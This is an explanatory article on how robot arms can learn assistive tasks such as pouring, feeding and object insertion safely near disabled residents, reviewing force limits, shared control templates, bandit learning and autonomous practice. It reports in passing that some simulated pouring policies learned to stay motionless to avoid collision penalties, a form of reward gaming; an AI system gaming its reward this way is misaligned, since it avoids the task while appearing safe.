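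According to a footnote in the draft, designers who use certain other standards should consider whether the figures suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". One of those standards is ISO 13855, the source of the 1.6 metres a second that SARA shield uses as the top speed of a human body part. The warning could equally apply to people with spasms.

ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, and the update was still a proposal in May 2026. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the update covers hazards, risk assessment and different uses, but sets no limits and proposes no test methods that would deal with the complexities of people and robots working together. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, considers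 these omissions a problem.

Leaving out numerical limits has some merit, because home users differ far more than factory workers, and a single limit could be too strict for one resident and dangerous for another. A risk assessment requires the manufacturer to consider the actual user. But the manufacturer still has to program a number into the robot, and the obvious choice is the existing limit for healthy adults.

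### Force limits while the robot is learning

The limits so far have applied to arms that were not learning. *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) applied such a limit to a real arm while it learned to push industrial connectors together with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres. The arm learned only the insertion, starting from 20 demonstrations, and fixed programs handled the approach and the reset. A person could take over at any time by holding a button.

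While the arm moves freely, its controller may command up to 30 newtons in each direction. Once the sensor in the wrist registers a contact force F, the limit shrinks to

30 × [a + (1 − a) × e^(−F/θ)],

where a and θ are settings that the engineers choose so that the force settles at 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water. As an illustration, take a = 0.12 and θ = 1.7, and suppose the policy keeps pushing as hard as it can. A first contact of 20 newtons cuts the limit to 3.6. The lower force then lets the limit rise to 6.8, after which it falls to 4.1 and rises to 6.0, with smaller swings each time. With badly chosen settings the swings would not die out, and the paper gives a condition for avoiding this.

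When the researchers commanded 20 newtons against a rigid stop, the force settled to within 1 newton of the target after 0.3 seconds on average. The limit did not impair learning. After three hours, the robot succeeded in all 20 test attempts and took 3.5 seconds on average, one second less than when a human expert steered it. A similar method without the fixed programs reached a 65% success rate after the same three hours. By the end of training, people no longer had to intervene.

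This is real exploration under a force limit, but the contact is with a connector rather than skin. The limit also does not reduce the energy the arm builds up before contact, and most of the initial impact falls within the 0.3 seconds. SARA shield limits the impact but leaves lasting pressure to another program. The two would complement each other beside a resident, although no experiment seems to have combined them.

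Even five newtons could injure someone if the arm pressed on a small area for too long. On one square centimetre of skin, that force produces a pressure of 50 kilopascals, about three times normal arterial blood pressure, which could cut off the blood supply to that spot. This does no harm for a few seconds, but over several hours on a leg without feeling, it could cause a pressure sore. The total force can also reach nearly 9 newtons, because the limit applies separately to each direction.

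Mulkana and colleagues put the force into the reward instead. In ContactRL, a simulated robot learning to take objects from a palm received a safety reward of 50 − F whenever it touched the hand, where F is the force in newtons, so gentler contact earned a higher reward. A robot rewarded only for reaching the hand pressed harder than 50 newtons in 52% of episodes. Adding the safety reward reduced this to 13%, and further terms for smooth movement and for slowing down near the hand reduced it to 0.2%.

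That strongly supports teaching a robot to be gentle in simulation, where a flat half-kilogram plate stood in for the hand. It gives little support for practice in the home, because the robot learned to stay below 50 newtons by exceeding that limit. Even if only 0.2% of handovers exceeded it, a robot doing ten a day would do so once every 50 days on average. The reward formula also gives the robot 10 points for pressing with 40 newtons and none for staying away, which would be a dangerous incentive near someone's throat.

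In the trials with people, the shield capped the arm's energy at 0.30 joules. This is below Thumm and colleagues' limit for blunt contact with a hand but nearly three times their limit for a face. With the assumed moving mass of 0.93 kilograms, the cap allows a speed of 0.80 metres a second. If the arm's effective mass was higher, its energy at that speed was above 0.30 joules.

In the 360 handovers, the force always stayed below 10 newtons, and it stayed below 7 in 95% of cases. By the rule of three, the rate of contacts at 10 newtons or more is at most about one in 120 handovers for people like the participants. But the participants were healthy, and the researchers had told them to be careful. In a separate test, the robot came within a centimetre of its target only half the time, and some participants moved their hands slightly to help it. A resident can't make up for a robot's poor aim,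 and a robot that misses a cheek by two centimetres may touch an eye.

### Harm that takes very little force

Some of the worst injuries an arm can cause a resident need hardly any force. A 200-millilitre cup of tea at 70°C gives off about 28,000 joules as it cools to body temperature, roughly 250,000 times the energy limit for the face. The arm could spill the tea over the resident while staying within every limit in the table. A resident who can't pull away or remove wet clothing will be burned more deeply.

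SARA shield partly covers sharp objects, but only if engineers have entered the most dangerous shape at the end of the arm. If the robot picks up scissors while the setting is still "blunt", the shield may allow 1.6 joules at the chest instead of the 0.02 joules allowed for a clamped edge, which is 80 times too much. This mistake is particularly likely with a robot that experiments with new objects. The table includes no pointed shapes, such as the prong of a fork, and no limits for the eye.

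Even a push within the chest's limit might tip over a seated resident who has no control of the trunk.

Tubes may be the hardest case, because the arm can cause harm without touching the body. Some people with late ALS breathe through a ventilator, and many residents have a urinary catheter or a feeding tube. An arm that hooks one of these and moves off slowly could pull it out. The shield's model of the person includes only body parts, so it wouldn't stop the arm, and the pull may be too weak for a force sensor to tell it from the drag of a blanket. A force limit low enough to protect the tube would leave the arm too weak to be useful, so the robot has to track where the tube is and keep away from it.

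## An arm that learned to pour within limits set in advance

Limiting how far a robot can tilt a thermos can help prevent spills, which a limit on force can't prevent. If a program holds the thermos upright until its spout is close to the mug, the robot doesn't have to learn by experiment not to tip it over someone's lap. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used limits like this in 2023 and 2024 to let a real arm learn to pour by trial and error.

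### Templates written for people

DLR's engineers first wrote these limits for people. Their assistive robot EDAN is an electric wheelchair with an arm, and its user steers it with a joystick or with skin sensors that pick up muscle signals. Either way, the user can control at most about three independent movements at once. Moving a gripper freely takes six (three for position and three for orientation), and the wheelchair and arm together have eleven.

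Quere, Hagengruber and colleagues (2020), in *Shared Control Templates for Assistive Robotics*, closed this gap with a template for each task. A template is a program that turns the user's three inputs into movements that suit the task and blocks movements that would spoil it. The team tested templates for three daily activities in a pilot experiment. With the pouring template, users finished more than twice as fast on average. Quere reports in *Learning and designing shared control skills from demonstrations for assistive robots* that people with motor impairments have since used the templates in the laboratory, in participants' homes and at the Cybathlon, a competition for assistive technology.

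In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Shared Control Templates* (2023), Padalkar, Quere and colleagues replaced the user with a learning policy, which supplied the three numbers that used to come from the joystick. This worked well because a template leaves some choices open, such as how fast to move and how much to pour, and the policy can explore those choices.

In DLR's *Shared Control support for activities of daily living*, the user steers the arm and keeps control of the robot throughout the task, and the swap also removes this protection.

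### The parts of the pouring template

The template divides pouring into three phases and switches between them automatically.

| Phase | What the three inputs control | Limits | Measure of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approach | Movement in three directions | Thermos upright and above the table | Distance from spout to mug |
| Tilt, from 30 cm away | Movement in three directions | Distance to the mug determines the tilt; thermos above the table | Distance from spout to mug |
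| Pour | One input for height, two combined for tilt | No sideways movement; limited tilt; thermos above the table and mug | Angle of tilt |

At each step, the template calculates where the policy's three numbers would take the thermos. If that position is beyond a limit, the template moves it back onto the limit. So if the policy keeps pushing down towards the table, the thermos slides along above the table, whereas the safety shields that brake an arm near a person would stop it.

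The template also provides most of the reward, because the distances that trigger each new phase show how far the task has progressed. A longer paper, by Padalkar, Quere and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding real-world reinforcement learning for in-contact manipulation tasks with Shared Control Templates*, gives the reward at each step as

r = r_end + 200 × (d_before − d_after) − |a|²,

where d is the measure of progress, and |a|² discourages large actions. The final term r_end is 200 for a success, −10 for a collision and zero otherwise. Bringing the spout 5 centimetres closer to the mug earns 10 points, and drifting back by the same distance costs 10, so the arm gains practically nothing by moving back and forth.

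That left the policy to learn only a good route to the mug, a height to pour from, and the right moment and angle to tip the thermos. It did not have to learn to hold the thermos upright on the way or to keep off the table. It also did not have to find the mug, because the researchers had fixed it in place and entered its position. They used two ping-pong balls instead of liquid, and on the real robot a person judged whether both had landed in the mug.

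### Learning with and without the template

Padalkar and colleagues compared four versions in simulation, using two standard learning algorithms, soft actor-critic and truncated quantile critics. They ran ten learning sessions for each combination, with up to 1,400 episodes each. The table shows roughly how many episodes the arm needed.

| Version | Soft actor-critic | Truncated quantile critics |
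| --- | --- | --- |
| No template, reward only at the end | Never learned | Never learned |
| No template, hand-designed reward for progress | 1,200 | 700 |
| Template, reward only at the end | 600 | 1,000 |
| Template, reward for progress | 250 | 250 |

The template and the progress reward each helped, and the arm learned fastest with both. With the second algorithm, a good reward without a template worked better than a template with a poor reward.

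The template made the clearest difference to safety. The simulated arm never collided when using it and spilled very little, mostly early on. Without the template, the soft actor-critic arm collided in a median (over the ten sessions) of 12% of episodes with the simple reward and 20% with the hand-designed one.

The other algorithm had much lower rates of spills and collisions without the template, between 2 and 5%. But Padalkar and colleagues found that in many of those sessions the arm had learned not to move, which avoided the penalty for collisions but missed the reward for pouring. A low collision rate is therefore weak evidence of safe learning unless the robot is also doing the task.

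The penalty may have been too small, since the reward for one success offset the penalties for twenty collisions. A larger penalty might have reduced the collisions, or it might have taught more of the arms to stay still.

### Sixteen minutes on a real arm

The researchers then had DLR's SARA, an arm with seven joints, learn to pour from scratch in five separate sessions. On average, it reached a 100% success rate within 65 episodes, which took 16 minutes, or about 15 seconds per episode, not counting the time somebody spent putting the balls back. The arm did not spill or collide, so its early failures were presumably episodes that ran out of time.

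Padalkar and colleagues did not try unconstrained learning on the real arm because they expected the collisions to cause too much wear. The comparison with unconstrained learning therefore comes only from the simulation.

The five sessions total about 325 episodes. By the rule of three, having no collisions in that many episodes rules out only collision rates above roughly one in 108. The template is a better reason to trust that the arm will avoid collisions, at least with the table and the mug, the only objects that counted as obstacles.

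The second task, which involved contact, was to press a clamp with five pegs into a grid of holes in a table. Neither the clamp's position in the gripper nor the position of the holes was known exactly. A fixed program picked the clamp up and carried it over the holes. The template then kept the clamp's orientation fixed and confined it to an upright box 8 millimetres wide, 8 millimetres deep and 10 centimetres high. Within that box, the policy used the measured force to guide the pegs into the holes. It learned to do this in 70 to 75 episodes, or about 17 minutes.

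The box limits where the clamp can go but not how hard the arm pushes, so the researchers also subtracted F²/12 from the reward at every step, where F is the contact force in newtons. At 12 newtons, the penalty is 12 points per step. Lowering the clamp by 10 centimetres and inserting it earns 80 points in total, which seven steps at 12 newtons, taking less than a second, would cancel.

With the force penalty, the arm pushed with much less force while learning and learned just as quickly. Both versions used the template, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding the penalty. Without the penalty, the arm reached 100% success but kept exploring, then began to push too hard and fail again. If a resident were nearby, that would be a good reason to freeze the policy as soon as it works well enough.

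### Giving the policy only safe directions

A template corrects an action after the policy outputs it. The constraint-manifold method instead gives the policy only directions of movement that keep the constraints satisfied. Liu's team used this method for the air hockey robot and the robot that carried a cup of water.

Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), written by the method's developers, explains it by analogy. A point that moves only along the surface of a sphere stays on the sphere, whichever direction it takes. The policy can therefore pick any direction along the surface, even at random, without breaking the rule.

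Real controllers move in small steps, so each step takes the point slightly off the surface. On a sphere with a radius of one metre, a step of 1 centimetre ends about 0.05 millimetres above the surface, and a step of 10 centimetres about 5 millimetres. These errors would build up, so the controller keeps steering the robot back. Engineers can make the violations as small as they like, but never exactly zero.

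Most limits in a home are boundaries, not surfaces to stay on. To handle a boundary, the method adds an extra variable. Suppose the gripper has to stay above a height z₀ over the mattress. In a simple version, the engineers write

z − z₀ = ½μ²,

where z is the gripper's height and μ is the extra variable. The right-hand side can't be negative, so every combination of z and μ that satisfies the equation also respects the limit. Moving along this curve, the gripper descends at a speed proportional to μ, which shrinks as it nears the limit. The same action lowers the gripper about a third as fast at 1 centimetre above the limit as at 10, and not at all once it gets there.

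A person's shape is harder to describe with a formula, so for their 2022 experiments Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the distance from any point to the surface of a human body, and used this distance as a constraint. In simulation, the robot had about nine collisions in two million steps of learning. They then ran the trained policy near a person on a real TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with two arms. It succeeded in 24 of 25 trials and had no collisions, but so few trials are still consistent with a collision rate of about 11%. The robot also needed a motion capture system to locate the person. The researchers considered learning from scratch on the real robot impractical.

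The method has a further weakness when the robot does not control everything that moves. Its developers point out that it checks safety at each step, not over a whole movement. They compare this to prey that can dodge each predator and still end up surrounded. Similarly, a robot reaching between a resident's arm and the bed rail could make only safe moves until the arm spasmed and closed the gap behind it.

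In later theoretical work, Liu and colleagues proved that a robot close to the permitted surface returns to it, and that disturbances cause only bounded violations. The bound depends on how large the disturbance can be, so the result is more useful when a motor is slightly inaccurate than when a person's arm disturbs the robot.

Padalkar and colleagues note that this method needs constraints written as smooth mathematical formulas, while templates can use any rule an engineer can program. However, the templates only had to account for a fixed table and mug.

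### Taking limits from demonstrations

Later work has tried to reduce how much engineers have to write by hand. In *A probabilistic approach for learning and adapting shared control skills* (2024), Quere, Stulp and colleagues derived a template's limits from demonstrated gripper movements and let the user's commands adjust those limits to new surroundings. EDAN picked up an object with a template made this way. *Towards shared control in clutter* extends the templates to crowded scenes, including one with five possible tasks.

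In his doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Padalkar (2026) used demonstrations to guide exploration. A person moved the SARA arm by hand five times through plugging in a BNC connector, a cable plug that locks with a twist. The arm could not do the task by copying these movements alone. Padalkar's method used them as a baseline and let the policy depart from them further where the demonstrations differed than where they agreed. Engineers also set a hard limit of 2 millimetres to each side. The arm learned the task in about 45 episodes.

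In a simulated test of this method, a robot had to pass through a narrow gap, and nobody had entered the walls as limits. It avoided them anyway because all nine demonstrations went through the gap in nearly the same way, so the robot hardly explored there.

This could teach a robot to be careful near a resident's face if caregivers always approach it the same way. But the method treats variation between demonstrations as room to explore, and a caregiver's movements over the bed may vary only because the resident was lying differently each time. Padalkar acknowledges that demonstrations may not always contain a suitable exploration strategy, and suggests engineers could then adjust the amount of exploration by hand.

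The first version also moved jerkily, because it planned a new path at every step without considering the previous path. An improved version included the arm's recent positions in each plan, so that the new path continued the old one. This reduced jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) by orders of magnitude. The arm still learned almost as quickly, in 44 episodes compared with 42 for the first version.

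Smooth movement matters when a quick nudge might trigger a resident's spasms. But the smoother arm was slower to correct high contact forces, which is a problem when it has just touched someone. Padalkar proposes smoothing the movement strongly in free space and less during contact. That would help if the robot could predict contact, but a spasm can cause it at any time.

The limits in the thesis still came from experts. Padalkar suggests that AI models trained on images and text could infer such limits for whole classes of objects. Such a model could probably infer that a full mug should stay upright, but it could not detect a pressure sore under a blanket.

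### Who writes the limits, and what they leave out

Someone has to write a template for each task, and a household has many tasks. Padalkar describes writing them as cumbersome, often requiring several rounds of design. But a template can be reused for similar objects by filling in new sizes and positions, so a manufacturer could write one pouring template for thousands of homes.

Padalkar and colleagues reply that designing a good reward can take just as much effort. Their hand-designed reward for pouring also had to divide the task into phases, switching 4 centimetres from the mug. It rewarded tilting around the correct axis and penalised tilting around the other two. The engineer needs the same knowledge to design a reward as to design a template, but the robot has to break a rule in the reward before it can learn it, while a template enforces the rule from the first episode.

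This argument is convincing against hand-designed rewards, but less so against methods such as Recap, which start from demonstrations and need little more than a record of which episodes succeeded. Those methods can take on new chores without an engineer writing out each one, but they lack the template's limits. For a resident, templates for a few frequent and risky tasks, such as pouring hot drinks, seem worth the extra work.

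Even a good pouring template would need more work before it handled hot drinks, because ping-pong balls don't splash or drip. The policy also received only the position and orientation of the thermos, so it couldn't distinguish a full thermos from a nearly empty one, which has to tip much further before anything comes out.

Fixed limits can also stop protecting a resident when furniture moves. Suppose an engineer sets a lower limit for the gripper 20 centimetres above the face of a resident who is lying flat. If a caregiver then raises the backrest by 30 degrees, a head 70 centimetres from the hinge rises by about 35 centimetres. The face is now above the limit, so the arm could hit the resident without breaking any rule. Rolling the bed half a metre to one side has a similar effect.

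Engineers can reduce this danger by attaching each limit to an object instead of to the room. The pouring template already measures distances from the mug, so if a camera tracked the mug, the limits would move with it. A bed could carry markers and a sensor for the backrest angle, and the robot could be programmed not to start if it couldn't detect them. For a wheelchair-mounted arm, limits around the seat stay correct wherever the chair goes, unless the seat tilts or reclines.

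The resident's body is the hardest thing to add to the pouring template, which has limits for the table, the mug and the thermos but none for a hand resting beside the mug. The limits also apply only to the gripper and what it holds, so the arm's elbow could swing into someone while the thermos stays within its limits. A shield or a force limit would have to cover both cases.

EDAN has a template for drinking from a mug, which brings the gripper up to the user's face. The user controls how close the mug comes and how far it tips, and can stop as soon as they cough. If an exploring policy controlled the distance and tilt instead, someone would have to specify in advance how far the user can open their mouth and how fast they can swallow, and revise those figures as a disease like ALS advances.

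## A feeding robot that tries new ways to pick up food while the user waits

Feeding is most dangerous at the mouth, but much of what a feeding robot has to learn is how to pick up food from the plate. A banana slice slips off a fork that goes straight down, and a raw carrot needs a firm push with the tines across it. Researchers at the University of Washington built a robot that experiments only with picking up food, so a resident can, in principle, sit beside it during the experiments and wait for the next bite.

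### Choosing among six motions

In *Adaptive Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Gordon, Meng and colleagues (2019) treated picking up food as a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning named after slot machines. The robot sees a piece of food, picks one of six ways to skewer it, and learns only whether that one worked, just as a gambler who pulls one lever learns only what that machine pays.

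The six motions combine three tilts of the fork with two directions for the tines, along the food or across it. Engineers programmed all six in advance, so they can test every movement the arm will make on the plate. The robot only has to learn which foods each motion will hold. This is a far narrower kind of exploration than adding random noise to each movement.

A neural network turns the picture of the food into a list of 2,048 numbers, x. For each motion a, the robot keeps a list of 2,048 weights, θₐ, and the weighted sum θₐ·x estimates the motion's chance of success. After each attempt, the robot updates the weights for the motion it used.

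The researchers compared two main rules for choosing a motion. Under the ε-greedy rule, the robot usually picks the motion with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks at random from all K motions. It therefore picks the top motion with probability 1 − ε + ε/K and each of the others with probability ε/K. With ε = 0.1 and six motions, the robot picks something other than the top motion in about 8% of attempts, and it keeps doing so long after it has learned which motion is best.

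The other rule, LinUCB (linear upper confidence bound), picks the motion with the highest score:

score = θₐ·x + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x).

The first term is the estimated success, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. Aₐ summarises the foods on which the robot has already tried motion a, and α sets how much the uncertainty counts. If all the food looked the same, the square root would be roughly 1/√n after n tries.

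Suppose the robot has tried going straight down 20 times and succeeded 12 times, and has tried a tilted fork twice and succeeded once. With α = 0.5, chosen for illustration, the scores are

- straight down: 0.60 + 0.5/√20 = 0.71
- tilted: 0.50 + 0.5/√2 = 0.85.

The robot tries the tilted fork, although its record is worse. If the attempt fails, the tilted fork's score drops to 0.33 + 0.29 = 0.62 and the robot goes back to straight down. If it succeeds, the score rises to 0.96 and the robot tilts the fork again. The ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1 would have picked the tilted fork only 5% of the time.

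### What it took to learn a new food

Gordon and colleagues tested the robot on foods they had left out of its training. They placed one piece at a time on a plate, with no diner present, and a person recorded the result. An attempt succeeded if the food was still on the fork five seconds after leaving the plate.

In the first experiment, the robot cycled through apple, banana and grape 20 times. It settled on the best motions after at most about ten failures per food. In the second, it started with what it had learned from thousands of attempts on other foods. This time LinUCB did best. A robot that always chose the motion with the highest estimated chance of success did poorly, because it kept retrying motions that had worked on earlier foods. Gordon and colleagues expected the success rate to approach about 75%, the level of a system already trained on the food.

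Data from other foods was not a good substitute for trying the new food itself. Without bananas in its training, the original network did worse on them than random choice would have, and adding more data about other foods lowered its performance on bananas further. But bananas are much the same in every home, so a manufacturer could do that learning once, in a laboratory. The case for learning in the home is stronger for food that varies between kitchens, such as carrots, which some caregivers cook softer than others.

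Gordon and colleagues concede that so many failures may be unacceptable in a single meal, but point out that they occur only once per food. If learning raises the success rate from 40% to 75%, the average bite takes 1.3 attempts instead of 2.5, so the robot makes up for ten wasted attempts after about nine bites. A caregiver could also spare the resident the wait by letting the robot practise on a few slices before the meal.

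The follow-up study, *Leveraging Post Hoc Context for Faster Learning in Bandit Settings* (Gordon, Roychowdhury and colleagues, 2020), added touch. Ripe and unripe banana slices, for example, can look alike but differ greatly in firmness. The robot used the first 50 milliseconds of force readings after contact to classify the food as hard, medium, soft or hard-skinned. These readings come too late to change the motion under way, but they help the robot learn more from each attempt. If the food turns out to be soft, the robot can apply what it knows about other soft foods.

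The robot tried to pick up eight unfamiliar foods, with eight attempts at each. Averaged over three runs, it failed 22 of 64 attempts with the sense of touch and 27.7 without it, for success rates of 66% and 57% while it was still learning. The improvement is useful, though three runs are too few to measure it precisely. *SAVOR* (2025) also combines sight and touch to choose how to pick up food.

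### Asking the user before trying

The user may already know something that would help the robot choose a motion, such as that the banana is ripe. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) let the robot ask the user which motion to use. The earlier theorems on asking for help covered mistakes that could be catastrophic, but a mistake here wastes a piece of fruit. The robot can therefore risk a guess, and the difficulty is deciding when to bother the user with a question.

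Their robot compares an optimistic estimate for the second-best motion with a pessimistic estimate for the best one. In the example above, the optimistic estimate for the tilted fork is 0.85, and the pessimistic one for straight down is 0.60 − 0.11 = 0.49. The gap is 0.37 (before rounding). The robot asks if

gap > w × predicted workload,

where w is a weight that the engineers choose. With w = 1 and a predicted workload of 0.3, the robot asks. If it has just asked several questions and the predicted workload has risen to 0.5, it tries the tilted fork without asking.

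To predict the workload, the researchers ran an online study of 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without any. Participants answered a robot's questions, sometimes while doing sums or transcribing a video, and rated how demanding this was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.40 among those with real or simulated limitations and 0.36 among the rest.

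Nineteen people then tested the robot with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. Eighteen had no mobility limitations, and one had severe limitations from multiple sclerosis. The robot mostly asked about the banana and handled the other two by itself. Its success was 26% higher than with LinUCB alone, and the change in the users' workload was 47% lower than when it always asked. The participant with multiple sclerosis also rated the robot's success higher than LinUCB's, but found all the methods equally undemanding, perhaps from being used to asking for help every day.

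The simulations are less encouraging for residents. The table shows results for the same rule with workload models from different groups, at a setting that slightly favoured success over low workload.

| Method | Share of foods it asked about | Average chance of success per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never asking | None | 29% |
| Selective, model from people without limitations | 87% | 67% |
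| Selective, model from everyone | 67% | 50% |
| Selective, model from people with limitations and therapists | 33% | 34% |
| Always asking | All | 73% |

When the model came from the people most like residents, the robot asked much less and did only slightly better than if it had never asked. Asking fewer questions led to more failed attempts, and some users would surely prefer the questions. The figures for a robot that always asks are also optimistic, because the simulated user always knew the best motion.

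### Meals at home

The University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) explains that the team ran its earlier studies in a laboratory because testing one component requires controlling the rest of the meal. A real meal can include conversation, bad lighting and a laptop in the way.

In the home trial reported in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, the robot still learned during meals. It used LinUCB to choose among seven motions for picking up food. One man, paralysed by a spinal cord injury high in the neck, used the robot to feed himself ten meals in five days. He and five other people also each ate a meal on campus, where the robot picked up the food in 137 of 182 attempts (75%). At home, its success rate reached 80% in five of the ten meals. Earlier research considered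 that rate good enough for practical use. Neither study compared the learning robot with one that had stopped learning, so it is unclear how much the learning helped.

The learning algorithm had no influence on how the robot moved near the user's mouth. By default, the fork waited until the user started the transfer. It then moved in a straight line and stopped at a distance he had chosen. The controller aborted the approach if the force exceeded 1 newton, while the limit for picking up food was as high as 50 newtons. For other movements, the planning program added a virtual wall about 30 centimetres in front of his face.

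This part was kept fixed, but it still did not work well. The fork came towards him at eye level however he adjusted the settings. Reflections from his forehead interfered with the face detector until a caregiver put a cap on him. When the lighting was too poor, he steered the fork to his mouth himself, and he found an arm position from which this took a single button press. More practice with a banana would not fix these problems, because they came from the robot's cameras and its planned path. A resident who could not operate the app would have needed a caregiver to take over.

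During the campus meals, people who used voice control or a mouth joystick could not operate the robot while chewing or talking, so a robot that asks for help at every bite would have to wait for them to swallow.

Another home study used no trial-and-error learning. In *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025), a robot served six meals to two people, one with multiple sclerosis and one with a spinal cord injury. General AI models identified the food and chose from a fixed library of skills. The users could ask in ordinary language for changes such as faster feeding or a deeper dip into the whipped cream. A language model turned each request into new settings, and a program accepted them only within ranges the engineers had set. For example, the speed could only be low, medium or high.

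This robot picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts (87%). The foods and equipment differed from those in the Washington trial, so comparing the two rates is not a fair test of whether learning helps. But this robot reached a useful success rate with real meals, and adapted to its user, without exploring. The language model sometimes misinterpreted requests. When one user asked to confirm the end of a sip with a button, the model also made that change for bites and wiping. She noticed and corrected the error, and the limits on the settings would have applied even if she hadn't.

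The user with the spinal cord injury could hardly move his head, so the robot had to put the food inside his mouth. It tracked his head continuously and used a controller that gives way under pressure. He ate from a silicone fork, and its holder was designed to snap under excessive force. Advanced Science News' *Using machine learning robotic feeding system empowers users with mobility issues* explains that a robot needs such precautions because some users can open their mouths only about 2 centimetres, and a spasm may come while the utensil is inside.

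*Kiri-Spoon* (2025) tested a different remedy for dropped food, a flexible spoon, in a care residence. Four residents and their occupational therapists compared it with an ordinary spoon on the Obi, a commercial feeding robot that uses preprogrammed movements. A utensil that holds food more securely leaves the robot less to learn. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (February 2026) reported positive results for safety and comfort from real-world trials, but still listed cost, complexity and limited adaptability as barriers.

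### From the plate to the face

Limiting exploration to the plate keeps the user safe only if the robot carries nothing dangerous from the plate to the user's face. A failed attempt is usually harmless, because the food stays on the plate or drops back onto it. An attempt that counts as a success needs more care, because the robot then brings the food to the user's face.

In the Washington experiments, a pickup counted as a success if the food stayed on the fork for five seconds. A piece of potato that hung from one tine and fell off after eight seconds would therefore count as a success. The robot would learn to use that motion more often, and the potato would fall on the way to the mouth. Nanavati and colleagues list food falling off the fork among the things that can go wrong during a meal. If it happened to one bite in 50, a meal of 30 bites would have a 45% chance of at least one fall.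 Cold food in the lap is a nuisance, but hot food can burn a resident who cannot brush it away.

If the user turns the feature on, the same team's robot checks that there is food on the fork before it moves on. It stores the shape of the empty fork and looks for anything extra in the depth image. This detects whether food is present, but not whether it is loose, too hot or too big to swallow safely. For example, a securely skewered grape can still choke someone with weak throat muscles.

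Engineers could add a checkpoint between picking up the food and bringing it to the user's mouth. The robot might hold each bite over the plate for as long as the trip to the mouth takes, shake the fork gently, and measure the food's temperature with an infrared sensor. When it tries a new motion, it could also return the first few bites to the plate instead of serving them. If the robot interrupts the user with a question, it seems better to ask whether the food is still too hot than which way to turn the fork.

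Another danger is that a spasm could throw the resident's hand onto the plate, under the fork. The six motions in the 2020 study push with up to 10, 20 or 25 newtons, because a carrot requires that much force. Those forces could drive the tines into the skin, and a force limit high enough for carrots would not prevent this. The Washington robot's planning program also has to allow contact with the table and with objects the camera has detected there, or the fork could never touch the food. The simplest protection is to put the plate where the resident's hands cannot reach it, rather than on an overbed table across the lap. This is little inconvenience to a resident who cannot use a fork.

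### Which other tasks can be divided

Many household tasks have a part that the robot could explore away from the body and a part that has to stay fixed.

| Task | Could be explored | Would have to stay fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drinking | Gripping different cups, with cold water in them | Bringing the straw to the lips |
| Putting on glasses | Picking them up and unfolding them | Sliding them over the ears |
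| Brushing teeth | Holding the brush and adding toothpaste | Brushing |
| Wiping the face | Picking up and wetting the cloth | The cloth's path and pressure |
| Dressing | Finding the opening of a sleeve | Pulling the sleeve over the arm |

Helping someone drink can be divided into stages about as well as feeding can. Cups vary widely, but the robot can check its grip before it comes near anyone. Once it has a good grip, the remaining movement is short and nearly the same every time.

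Face wiping and dressing can in theory be divided into steps that touch the body and steps that don't, but most of the skill is in the contact. A robot that has learned to wet a cloth still has to learn how hard to press on a sore cheek. Jenamani and colleagues avoid this problem by having the robot hold a soft wiping tool at the user's mouth and leaving the wiping to the user, which is little help to someone who cannot move their head.

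Dressing is even harder because the robot touches the body through the fabric for most of the task. How far a sleeve will go depends on how stiff the person's shoulder is that morning, and the robot can only find out by pulling. If it pulls in the wrong direction, it may strain the shoulder before any checkpoint could stop it.

The movements involved in giving medicine are easy to separate, since the robot can practise opening boxes and picking up tablets well away from the resident. But if it picks up the wrong tablet, it may still carry it to the resident's mouth perfectly, which makes the mistake harder to notice than a dropped tablet.

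## Robots that practise with nobody beside them

A robot that practises while the resident is elsewhere can't hurt them, so it can work on far more than picking up food. But it has to practise without a caregiver putting everything back after each attempt. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FIND, a system that kept a real arm practising for six hours, with a person stepping in 30 times.

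### Choosing a task that the scene allows

Some researchers have tried to make robots reset the scene themselves. Fang and colleagues argue that a robot able to restore any scene would already have much of the skill it is supposed to learn, since recovering a fallen mug can be harder than hanging it up. FIND therefore leaves the scene as it is and looks for something the robot can practise from there.

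The arm worked at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a stand for hanging the mug. Its eight tasks came in four pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing the drawer. It started with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, which the researchers had trained further on 50 demonstrations of each task, and then repeated this cycle:

1. A general AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, looks at a camera image and works out which of the eight tasks are possible. If the mug is already on its stand, the robot can take it off but can't hang it up.
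2. A program picks one of the possible tasks at random, favouring those at which the robot has recently done badly.
3. The arm attempts the task.
4. The AI model compares photographs from before and after the attempt and records a success or a failure. The result serves as the reward and updates the robot's record for that task.

In the second step, each possible task gets the weight

w = max(ε, 1 − p),

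where p is the robot's success rate over its last 20 attempts and ε is a small minimum. If three tasks are possible and the robot has been succeeding at them 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, their weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the program picks them with probabilities of about 8%, 33% and 58%. The minimum keeps well-learned tasks in the rotation, so the system can notice if the robot gets worse at one of them.

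On test images, the AI model was right about 96 of 100 task choices and all 100 pairs of photographs. That is accurate enough for learning to stack cubes, but the photographs show only the start and end of each episode. If the arm hit somebody's hand and still dropped the cube in the bowl, the episode would count as a success, and the robot would learn to move that way more often.

### A correction on top of a frozen policy

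FIND never changes the π0.5 model during practice. A smaller network learns to adjust the model's actions, and the arm carries out

action = frozen policy's action + α × correction,

where α limits the size of the correction. The correction starts at zero, so at first the robot behaves exactly as the frozen policy would. Ten further networks estimate how much future success to expect with and without the correction. The arm uses it only if their average estimate favours it by more than a set margin.

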